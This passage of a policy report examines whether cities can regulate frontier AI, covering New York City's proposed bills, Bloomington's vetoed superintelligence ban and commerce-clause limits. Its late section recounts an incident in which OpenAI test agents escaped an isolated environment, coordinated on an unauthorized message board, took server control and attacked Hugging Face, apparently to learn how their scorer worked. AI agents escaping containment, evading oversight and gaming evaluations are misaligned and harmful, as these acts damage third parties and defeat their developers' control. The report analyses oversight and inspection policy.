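The Office of Technology and Innovation has more technical staff, including the city's cyber command, but it kept poor records of how it tested the MyCity chatbot. More realistically, the city could approve a short list of independent validators, publish what they must test, and pay a few experts to repeat some of the tests. It could charge developers a fee to cover the cost. The city would also have to say which updates require a new report.

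### Lawsuits and rewards for insiders

The right to sue would need fewer city experts, because each side would bring its own to court. It would cover harm from jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules. A plaintiff would have to prove that the misuse was foreseeable, that reasonable safeguards were missing, and that this caused the harm. Lawyers could demand the developer's internal records during the lawsuit, which may give the public more information than a hearing does.

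A lawsuit could also reach conduct that a sales ban would miss. If a fraudster in another state used a jailbroken model to steal from someone in Queens, the developer might have to defend itself even though the fraudster wasn't a New York customer. But nobody can sue until someone has been hurt. A developer might also have too little money to pay the claims from a catastrophe, in which case it would fear lawsuits less than the danger warranted.

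The reward for whistleblowers looks generous but could be tiny. Shore News Network puts it at 25 percent of what the city recovers, so a single maximum penalty would bring

25 percent × $25,000 = $6,250.

An engineer at a frontier developer would be risking a career for that reward. The reward also depends on a violation of city rules. Someone who revealed that a company was training a dangerous model in Texas might receive nothing, because training it there would not violate those rules.

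Protection from retaliation could matter more, since a worker need only reasonably believe that the threat they report is substantial and specific. It is unclear whose employees the bill covers. The city's existing whistleblower law protects city employees and those of certain contractors. If the bill only extends that law to people who report AI risks in those workplaces, it would help with products like MyCity but do little for an engineer in San Francisco.

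### What New York law allows

New York's constitution lets a city pass laws for the safety, health and well-being of "persons or property therein", so long as they don't conflict with the constitution or general state law. That grant fits a chatbot sold to Manhattan residents fairly well, but not a training run in another state, even if the consequences could reach Manhattan.

A recent case about climate change, another global risk, gives the city some legal support. New York City limits greenhouse gas emissions from large buildings, and owners argued that the state's climate act left the city no room to regulate them. In *Glen Oaks Village Owners v. City of New York* (2025), the state's highest court disagreed. The city's case was helped by a provision in the climate act that expressly kept people bound by local laws, and it is uncertain whether the RAISE Act has a similar provision. The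 buildings were also in the city, while most of the computers that run frontier models are not.

The validation rule faces a more specific objection. New York courts don't strike down a local law just because it forbids something the state hasn't regulated, but they may when the state has specifically permitted it. A developer that had filed the state's disclosure statement could argue that the state had permitted it to sell. The city would reply that filing a form is different from receiving a license. The city has the better argument, but the validation rule is still the part of the package most worth challenging in court.

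The other main proposals look safer under state law. The city can make incident reports a condition of its contracts, although a small vendor may not know about an incident at the developer whose model it uses. The city's human rights law already lets people sue private businesses, so a local right to sue would not be new.

State law could still supersede the council's bills. World Journal reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had not ruled out a state kill switch requirement. On 28 October she signed a law restricting how companion chatbots behave with children, which the state attorney general will enforce from 1 January, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). The council's bill on chatbot data could not conflict with that law. Each new state rule also gives companies another chance to argue that the legislature intended only the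 state to regulate the subject.

### No vote by early December

By 4 December, no vote, amendment, court filing or published legal opinion on any of the ten bills had come to light. SpaceX testified, so the council did not need to enforce its subpoena in court.

The council can pass technology laws quickly when it has the votes. On 12 November it banned surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing (Berg, 2026, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). The vote was 44–5 (Common Dreams, *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*). Menin sponsored that bill too, and Mamdani supported it. The consumer department will be able to investigate complaints and seek up to $1,000 per violation.

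Enforcing that law is much easier for the department than validation would be, because an inspector can compare the prices that two customers see without understanding how a company trained its software. On 3 December, the council passed six bills on e-bike safety, according to CBS News' *NYC Council passes 6 e-bike safety bills* (2026). When a reporter asked Menin about license plates, she said she personally supported registering e-bikes but that the law left registration to the state.

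## Bloomington's ban on superintelligence

New York's bills would let a company sell an AI system once an outside expert had checked it. Bloomington, Indiana, a university city of about 80,000 people, instead tried an outright ban on artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. On 4 November 2026 its council voted to bar anyone from distributing or deploying such a system, but the mayor vetoed the ordinance 15 days later.

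### What the ban covered

Ordinance 2026-29 applied to technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in intelligence and of improving itself autonomously, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*. It forbade any person or corporation to distribute superintelligence, or deploy it "into the premises of any citizen or business" in the city, for any purpose. The Safe AI Forever Institute, an advocacy group, published the prohibition after the vote, and RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026) reproduced it.

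This wording doesn't mention training, so a company could apparently have trained a superintelligent model in Bloomington without breaking the law, at least until it put the model to use. The ban also doesn't clearly apply to a model that escaped, because nobody would have distributed it. That is a large gap, because the law's sponsor, council member Dave Rollo, worries about AI systems escaping human control.

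The city could fine a continuing violation up to $2,500 a day. It could also refer a case to the county prosecutor, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Indiana law caps the fine for a first violation of most city ordinances at $2,500, so the council had little room to set a higher one. The ordinance also gave the city "complete enforcement discretion", so residents couldn't count on the city to act. Rollo cited that discretion in a memo assuring colleagues that the ordinance would create no financial liability.

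Rollo intended the ban to be temporary, and it could expire if Indiana passed a suitable law. Reports conflict on how else it could have ended. RedState, a conservative opinion site, described a rule requiring scientists to agree with 99.9999 percent certainty that the technology was safe, and then more than 95 percent of registered voters to approve. Indiana Public Media reported that the council had removed the 95 percent requirement by amendment. The local report is more likely to be right because it drew on an interview with Rollo. RedState also said that ordinary use of an app could be a violation, which the amendments were meant to rule out. It is less clear whether the requirement for scientific certainty survived.

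Dropping the voter threshold was sensible because no American city could expect 95 percent of its registered voters to turn out, let alone agree. Turnout in Austin's ride-hailing referendum was about 17 percent. Indiana cities also need the legislature's express permission to hold an election, as RedState pointed out.

### From a resolution to a veto

Bloomington's council had withdrawn an earlier resolution on the hazards of general AI after Indiana University raised unspecified concerns about its research funding, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. The council's attorney relayed those concerns roughly six hours before the meeting. A university vice provost attended but didn't speak.

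On 10 June 2026 the Bloomington Common Council voted 9–0 for a new resolution, *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It urged Congress to restrict the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) unless someone could guarantee that it posed no risk of extinction. The resolution described AGI as AI that would match and then surpass humans in all domains. It also asked other local governments to join in developing "shared democratic safeguards". Such a resolution states the council's opinion and is not binding.

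According to the resolution's opening paragraph, the computing power used to train AI grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2019, doubling every 3.43 months. These figures are inconsistent. At that rate, a 300,000-fold increase takes only about five years, and seven years would produce a more than 20-million-fold increase. The error doesn't affect the argument about extinction, but it suggests that nobody on the council checked the figures, and an ordinance that depends on a technical definition needs more careful work.

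Rollo introduced the ban in October. The council then removed possible fines for users, and Rollo said he had always meant to target developers and companies that deploy the technology. Seven members voted for the amended ordinance on 4 November, and the other two were absent.

Mayor Kerry Thomson received the ordinance on 9 November and had ten days to act. She announced on 19 November that she would not sign it (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). Indiana law treats an unsigned ordinance as vetoed.

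The council needed six votes to override her veto, one fewer than the ordinance had received. It had overridden Thomson before on symbolic measures, including a resolution for a ceasefire in Gaza that it passed 9–0 both times (The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council overrides mayor's veto of resolution on Gaza*). But Rollo told Askins that he hoped to work with Thomson on a version she might sign, which made an immediate override less likely.

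The council's next regular meeting was on 2 December. No report of an override had come to light by 4 December, so the ban does not appear to be in force. State law requires the override vote at the first meeting after the mayor's ten-day deadline, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council falls short of overriding Thomson veto of seasonal Kirkwood closure*. If the council did not vote at that meeting, Rollo would have to introduce a new ordinance.

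### How would the city recognize superintelligence?

Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared the ordinance to one that bans "drugs that are too strong" without defining how strong is too strong. State frontier AI laws at least use the amount of computation used in training as a measure. Bloomington named no test, score, or outside body to determine whether a system is superintelligent.

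Rollo has described the threshold in more than one way. Askins reports that he told a council meeting on 18 November that superintelligence would outperform humans across virtually all cognitive fields and improve its own technology without continuous supervision. Speaking to Indiana Public Media, he pointed to the moment when AI does essentially all of the training of new AI. A company could reach that point with a system that is still worse than people at many tasks and so doesn't meet the ordinance's definition.

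Even a good definition wouldn't give Bloomington access to the model. A police officer who saw an app on an office computer couldn't tell what model it used, and the developer would probably be in another state. Rollo conceded that the ban was unenforceable for now. He is right that it is better to have a rule before a dangerous technology arrives, but the ordinance gave the city no way to learn that the technology had arrived.

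### Did Bloomington have the authority?

Rollo argued that the city could act because no state or federal law covered the subject. His case is reasonable, since Indiana's Home Rule Act gives cities broad powers and the ban contradicted no specific law. But the act bars cities from prescribing the law for civil suits between private people, so a fine is legally much safer than Rollo's suggestion of local laws that let individuals sue AI companies for harm.

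The state could also take the power away. Indiana's legislature stopped Bloomington from banning plastic shopping bags (Brackney, *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do*). Council member Sydney Zulich at first abstained on a 2024 resolution against a pipeline because she feared that it would make the city a target for the legislature (The B Square Bulletin, *2 change votes, Bloomington city council overrides mayoral veto of anti-pipeline resolution*). If legislators overrode the superintelligence ban with a law as broad as Texas's, the city could lose its power over ordinary AI as well.

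### Research and private computers

Thomson worried that the ban would discourage researchers and entrepreneurs from investing in Bloomington. Rollo had anticipated this objection at the council meeting the night before her statement. He said that superintelligence was "emphatically not" what local businesses or the university were using, and praised the university's work on AI under human oversight.

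The wording supports him, because the ban didn't prohibit research. Investors might still avoid Bloomington because they can't tell exactly what the ban covers. Biogen accepted strict regulation in Cambridge partly because it could tell what the rules required. But there is no evidence that any company changed its plans because of Bloomington's vote, and most companies have little reason to change them over a ban on a product that doesn't exist.

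The mayor's objection about surveillance was more serious. In WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), she called the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling". To find every forbidden AI system, a city would have to learn what people ran on their own computers. Three weeks before the vote, the council had passed its ban on license plate readers to protect residents from government surveillance.

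Removing the fines for users reduced this problem. A developer that openly sold a superintelligent system in Bloomington would advertise it, so the city could find the violation on the company's website. Monitoring would matter more if a local business secretly ran such a system or somebody downloaded an open-weight model. The council could have addressed most of Thomson's concern by limiting enforcement to public offers and expressly forbidding searches of private devices.

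### Hundreds of cities at once

Rollo's main defense was that enforcement had never been the law's purpose. He admitted that a fine of $2,500 a day wouldn't matter to OpenAI. But he asked people to imagine "a quilt work of hundreds of cities" with the same law, which he argued would force state and national lawmakers to take the danger seriously.

Suppose 300 cities of Bloomington's size passed the ban, and each fined the same developer every day:

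300 × $2,500 × 365 = about $274 million a year.

That is about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's reported annualized revenue in May. The cities would have about 24 million people, or 7 percent of the US population. The money would matter little, so Rollo's plan depends on whether politicians would notice.

Before Bloomington voted, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already proposed a permanent national ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Their bill would also create a federal department to oversee advanced AI. Bloomington's vote didn't prompt the bill, though local support might help such a bill attract votes.

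Thomson credited the ordinance with advancing a national conversation, but it also drew ridicule. Cate said he had sent people articles about the vote and all of them laughed out loud. No other city appears to have copied the ban by early December, though a month is a short time for that.

Indiana is also an unlikely place for a local law to lead to a state one, because its legislature is part-time, and in the antismoking study local laws made such legislatures less likely to act. Bloomington has only about 1 percent of the state's population, so its ban would probably have little effect on the legislature either way.

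### What nuclear-free zones achieved

In the 1980s, thousands of local governments around the world tried something very similar by declaring themselves nuclear-free zones. Manchester, England, did so in 1980. In 1982, Garrett Park, Maryland, became the first American town to do the same, and more than 150 American communities had joined by the end of the decade.

Many of the declarations only expressed opposition to nuclear weapons. Stronger ones banned producing or storing them within city limits, and some barred the city from buying from or investing in weapons contractors. Those purchasing rules could still have effects long afterward. In 2009, Berkeley's public library had to seek an exemption from the city's 1986 law because 3M, which serviced its checkout machines, would not sign the required nuclear-free form.

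Most places had no weapons industry, so they lost almost nothing by passing a ban. But in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Draper Laboratory designed missile guidance systems, voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons work by about three to two in 1983. National politicians could reasonably discount declarations from towns that had nothing to lose. Bloomington's ban has the same weakness because the city has no frontier developer to drive away.

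The movement also lost its main court case. Oakland's voters passed a measure in 1988 that restricted nuclear weapons work and the transport of nuclear materials. The federal government sued, and in 1990 a federal judge struck the measure down for interfering with national authority over defense and atomic energy. Purely symbolic declarations gave the government little to challenge. Bloomington's ban had no comparable federal program to obstruct, but it could conflict with a national law on frontier AI.

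There is little evidence that the nuclear-free zones changed American policy. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles, and much larger cuts followed the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev's changes to Soviet policy explain these reductions far better than town ordinances do. The wider peace movement may have made arms control more attractive to American leaders, but the zones were a small part of that movement, which also held mass demonstrations and won state referendums for a nuclear freeze.

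New Zealand offers better support for Rollo. By the mid-1980s, most New Zealanders lived in places that had declared themselves nuclear-free. The Labour government elected in 1984 refused visits by nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships, and in 1987 parliament made the whole country a nuclear-free zone. The local declarations probably showed politicians that the policy was popular. But Labour had already opposed the ship visits, and French nuclear tests in the Pacific had angered the public for years. Parliament also had only one chamber, and the government had an immediate decision to make about particular ships.

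American city and state measures against apartheid are another encouraging precedent. By 1986, when Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto, dozens of cities and states had moved pension funds or purchases away from companies in South Africa. The effect of these measures is hard to isolate because protests and events in South Africa also mattered, but the measures did require governments to give something up.

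Rollo and Thomson could borrow that approach in a revised ordinance. Cate suggested that Bloomington focus on what it could realistically control, such as how it buys digital technology. The city could refuse to buy or use any AI system that rewrites itself without human supervision, and require vendors to disclose whether their products do this. It could check its own contracts without looking at anyone's private computer. One city's refusal would cost a developer almost nothing, but other cities could copy the rule without needing to explain how they would enforce it.

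## Is frontier AI beyond the reach of local government?

Fred Cate advised Bloomington to focus on what it can control, which assumes that a city can't control frontier AI itself. Several critics of local and state AI laws have defended that view in detail. Most write about states, but their arguments usually apply more strongly to cities, which have smaller markets and fewer legal powers.

### The case that cities can't reach it

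Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that a developer can't train a separate model for each jurisdiction, because a training run takes months and can't easily be divided by place. If one state changes how a company trains, it changes the product for everyone. This is a good argument against local rules on training, but a weaker one against rules on sales, since a company can add a filter for one market or keep a finished model out of it.

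Harms also cross borders. The economist Wallace Oates argued in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) that a public service should ideally come from a government that covers exactly the people who benefit. If New York City prevented a global AI catastrophe, its 8.5 million residents would be about 0.1 percent of the people protected. A city normally does too little in such cases because it pays the whole cost for a small share of the benefit. With frontier AI, a city could also do too much, since the developer and its customers elsewhere would pay most of the cost.

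Firms can also leave. In *City Limits* (1981), the political scientist Paul Peterson argued that cities compete for mobile businesses and must avoid policies that drive them out. Reza Chowdhury, writing in AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), expects companies to respond to New York's bills by blocking customers there or launching late rather than by moving, because the bills would still apply to a company that moved to Austin and kept selling in New York. Google has about 14,000 employees in the city and can hire more compliance staff, which a 14-person startup can't do. The council could answer much of this objection with a revenue threshold like the states'.

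Chowdhury also doubts that a city can judge the technology, and asks who would certify the outside validators. The companies had trouble with similar questions at the council's October hearing. Shane Cahill of Meta gave no figure for the risk from Meta's models and said he didn't have the company's assessment framework available, according to Infobae's *Nueva York impulsa controles para la inteligencia artificial tras una audiencia* (2026). That is a reason to want outside testing, but it doesn't mean a city can do it.

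The last objection is that city rules can be undemocratic because they affect people who can't vote in the city. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political theorist Robert Dahl set out the principle of affected interests, now often called the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. Frazier similarly argues that states acting as national saviors disenfranchise millions of Americans who never elected them. A developer's customers in Ohio can't vote for New York's council, even if the council's rule delays a product they want.

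The same principle counts against almost every alternative. New Yorkers, for example, have no vote in California's legislature or on OpenAI's board. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that, taken seriously, the principle would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Frazier would rely more on experiments by private companies, partly under flexible rules that governments supervise. Customers could then take their business elsewhere, but a bystander harmed by a model would have no such choice. The principle is a good reason to prefer national or international rules to a city's, but not to prefer having no public rules at all.

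*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) proposes that Congress govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, so they have an interest in lighter rules on developers. Their division is sensible if Congress regulates AI development. Until it does, the division leaves development mostly unregulated outside the few states with frontier AI laws.

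### The case that they can

A developer can train a model anywhere, but it needs customers in particular places. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) named the "California effect" after the state's strict car emission standards, which spread because manufacturers wanted to sell there. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) extended the idea to the European Union, arguing that a government can set standards far beyond its borders if it has a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. It must also regulate something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make different versions.

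New York City meets some of these conditions. Its customers won't move to get a chatbot, and a developer that tests a model for New York can use the test report elsewhere. As Frazier points out, training can't be divided by place, which helps the city because a costly change made for one big market will probably reach all the others. But the EU has about 50 times as many people, and the city is weakest at enforcement. A small city has hardly any of this power over developers.

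There is also an argument for having many governments at work. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) called metropolitan areas with many independent centers of decision "polycentric." Elinor Ostrom tested the idea by studying police departments. She reported in *Beyond Markets and States* (2010) that smaller departments generally served similar neighborhoods at least as well as larger ones, but that services such as crime laboratories benefited from a larger scale.

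Her finding suggests dividing AI oversight by task. A city is well placed to notice that a chatbot gives landlords illegal advice or that driverless cars block fire engines. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is more like running a crime laboratory, because it needs scarce experts and expensive equipment. Having many overseers helps only if they look at different evidence. Fifty cities that read the same safety report from a developer will probably miss the same error. Ostrom's approach also depends on learning from mistakes, which is much harder if the first serious one is a catastrophe.

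Local government can also give people a say when nobody else does. Gerald Frug argued in *The City as a Legal Concept* (1980) that American cities are weak because of legal choices, and that stronger cities would let people take part in decisions that shape their lives. City Council Speaker Julie Menin argued more practically that New York had to act because the federal government was letting AI companies regulate themselves, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. New York State had already passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which weakens her argument.

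### What the commerce clause allows

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have held that this power also limits states and cities, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit, called the dormant commerce clause, is aimed mainly at protectionism. In *Dean Milk Co. v. Madison* (1951), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin city's ordinance that let shops sell pasteurized milk only if it came from a plant within five miles of the central square. Madison could have protected its residents by inspecting distant plants and charging the dairies for the inspections.

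The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. The state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Two farm groups sued, but they conceded that the law treated farmers inside and outside California alike, which left them with two arguments.

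The challengers in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, as *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* notes. Many ordinary laws influence what companies do elsewhere, and a rule against all of them would endanger taxes, environmental laws and many other laws.

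The farm groups also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Five justices thought the complaint plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six thought courts could weigh such a burden against noneconomic benefits. The groups lost on this claim too, because only the four dissenters accepted both points. A developer could therefore avoid dismissal of a similar case by persuading one of the other two justices who accepted such weighing that a city's AI rule was a heavier burden than California's pork law.

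Suppose New York City required an outside expert to validate a model before anyone sold it in the city. The rule would probably pass the discrimination test, because it would bind a Brooklyn startup as well as a San Francisco developer. The council should avoid requiring validators to be based in New York, because that requirement would make the rule look like Madison's milk ordinance.

*Ross* also supports city rules about conduct elsewhere, provided that the rules apply to local sales. Penalizing a developer for an earlier sale in another state would be riskier. Perault and Ramaswamy describe a 2025 federal appeals court ruling against a Minnesota law on insulin prices. The law regulated what manufacturers charged wholesalers, even outside Minnesota, if the drug eventually reached a customer in the state. By the same reasoning, New York could more safely penalize a software company that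 sells an unvalidated chatbot in Brooklyn than the developer that licensed the model to it in Texas.

The size of the burden is harder to predict. Pork producers could change all their farms, separate the pork meant for California, or stop selling there. An AI developer could validate its model for everyone, offer New Yorkers an older model, or withdraw. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* objects that AI is more closely tied to interstate commerce than earlier technologies were. Perault and Ramaswamy add that users can easily evade a developer's attempt to block one state. This problem is worst for open-weight models.

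Repeated testing would be affordable for the largest companies. Suppose 50 cities each demanded a separate $1 million validation of the same model:

50 × $1 million = $50 million.

That is about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's reported annualized revenue in May. A small developer might not be able to pay it, so cities would do well to accept each other's reports. Contradictory rules would be harder to defend. The Court has struck down some local rules on trucks and trains because they held up traffic between states, and a developer would argue that online services fall under those cases rather than the one on pork.

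On the benefit side, the farm groups conceded that a state may often act on "imperfectly understood" health risks from goods sold within its borders. The city could apply the same reasoning to AI, so it wouldn't have to prove how likely a catastrophe is. But it would have to explain how validating products sold in New York protects New Yorkers when the same model could still harm them if used somewhere else.

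A city's buying power shouldn't invalidate its rule either. Justice Brett Kavanaugh worried that California's market was so lucrative that its laws could dictate how farmers worked in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues, replied that striking down laws for that reason would give voters in small states more power over local sales than voters in large states have. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant*, Kavanaugh suggested that other parts of the Constitution might matter in future cases.

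Courts have barely tested how the commerce clause applies to AI laws, and the lawsuits over Colorado's AI Act didn't settle the question. xAI's suit included a commerce clause claim, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, while the Justice Department relied on equal protection. Even the International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes a patchwork of state rules, reads *Ross* as a sign that judges are becoming less willing to strike down laws for their effects elsewhere. A narrow validation rule would therefore probably survive a commerce clause challenge, and state preemption is the greater threat to it.

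### Could a local rule have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The tests ran in an environment meant to isolate the models from the internet and from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that about 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on a task, communicated through an unauthorized message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had been given impossible tasks.

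The warning signs began two months earlier. This timeline comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8–26 May | Left notes for each other on an internal software server, and later used it to reach the internet | Around 26 May, an internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
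| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server during a cybersecurity test | Staff investigated an alert, but on-call responders advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found the break-in, took the server offline and made repairs; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
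| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led staff to connect the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July; OpenAI announced it the next day |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signs could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several of them.

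Rules on deployment and purchasing would not have applied. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no city had bought or approved it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, but the agents in the test ran with reduced safeguards, so a validation report on the public version would have described a different system. A data-center permit would not have covered the test either.

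Inspection could have worked in principle. Imagine that San Francisco had kept the power to send inspectors to OpenAI, as Cambridge sent them to its laboratories. The agents had reached the internet by 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If inspectors came once a year on a random day, the chance that they would come during those 46 days was

46 ÷ 365 = about 13 percent.

Quarterly visits would raise the chance to about 50 percent. But if the alert of 27 June was the first sign an inspector could have recognized, only 14 days remained, and that chance would fall to about 15 percent.

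An inspector would also have had to find the problem, and METR's investigation shows how much work that takes, even when everyone already knows that something went wrong. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company. They had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, though METR says that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. A city inspector without OpenAI's cooperation would have learned far less.

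METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Continuing access of that kind would suit the problem better than occasional visits. The inspector would also need a clear rule for stopping a test, because OpenAI's responders saw a serious alert on 27 June and let the run continue. A rule suspending similar tests after any unauthorized internet access could have applied in late May, but California's preemption clause would stop San Francisco from imposing one.

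A whistleblower law would have been less likely to help. Some employees had seen important evidence, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognized the message board's significance by early July. Even with the protection in New York's bill, someone who thought the agents' notes were merely odd would have had no reason to report them. OpenAI's report doesn't describe anyone who raised a serious warning and suffered for it, and California law already protected the company's safety staff from retaliation. A city hotline would have helped only if an employee understood the danger and the city could act within weeks.

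Liability might have helped if the fear of a lawsuit had made OpenAI more careful beforehand. At the October hearing, Menin asked whether the companies would accept legal responsibility for serious harm. According to Infobae, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that the company took its responsibility for safety very seriously, which doesn't answer the question.

The council's liability bill might not cover this case. As AlleyWatch describes it, people could sue when a third party exploits a company's failure to maintain reasonable safeguards. Here, OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during a company test, without any third party misusing them. Hugging Face might still have a claim under ordinary negligence law, but the council should extend the bill to harm that a developer's systems cause without an outside attacker. That change would give developers a reason to contain their tests better,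 while leaving the decision to stop a test with them.

### Where a city can act

The table applies the report's four questions to an American city at each stage of a model's life. The answers are judgments about the usual case, and state law can change them.

| Stage | Does the city have authority? | Can it observe a violation? | Can the firm leave cheaply? | Can the city act before adoption? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
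| Training | Rarely. California bars local rules on catastrophic risk, and a building permit doesn't control what a company trains | No, because the machines reveal little without the developer's help | Yes. It can train elsewhere and keep its staff where they are | In theory, but the city may not know that a training run is planned |
| Internal use | Rarely, for the same reasons | Hardly. OpenAI itself took more than a week to connect its agents to the attack | Mostly. It can move the computing work more easily than the staff | Only with continuing access and the power to stop a test |
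| Public release | Possibly, if the state hasn't preempted the rule and it applies to local sales | Partly. The city can check for a validation report but may struggle to judge the tests | Yes in a small city; withdrawing from New York would cost much more | Yes, if sales need approval first; an open-weight model can still arrive from elsewhere |
| Sale to a government | Usually, because the city chooses what it buys | Yes, if the contract provides for testing, logs and audits | Yes, but the city then avoids the product too | Yes, before signing; it is harder when a vendor adds AI to software already in use |
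| Use by residents | Partly. It can regulate some uses by landlords and businesses, unless a higher law prevents it | Mostly through complaints, since searching private devices would be intrusive | A local business can't easily move; a developer can block the city's users, though imperfectly | Seldom. Many residents start using a product before the council discusses it |
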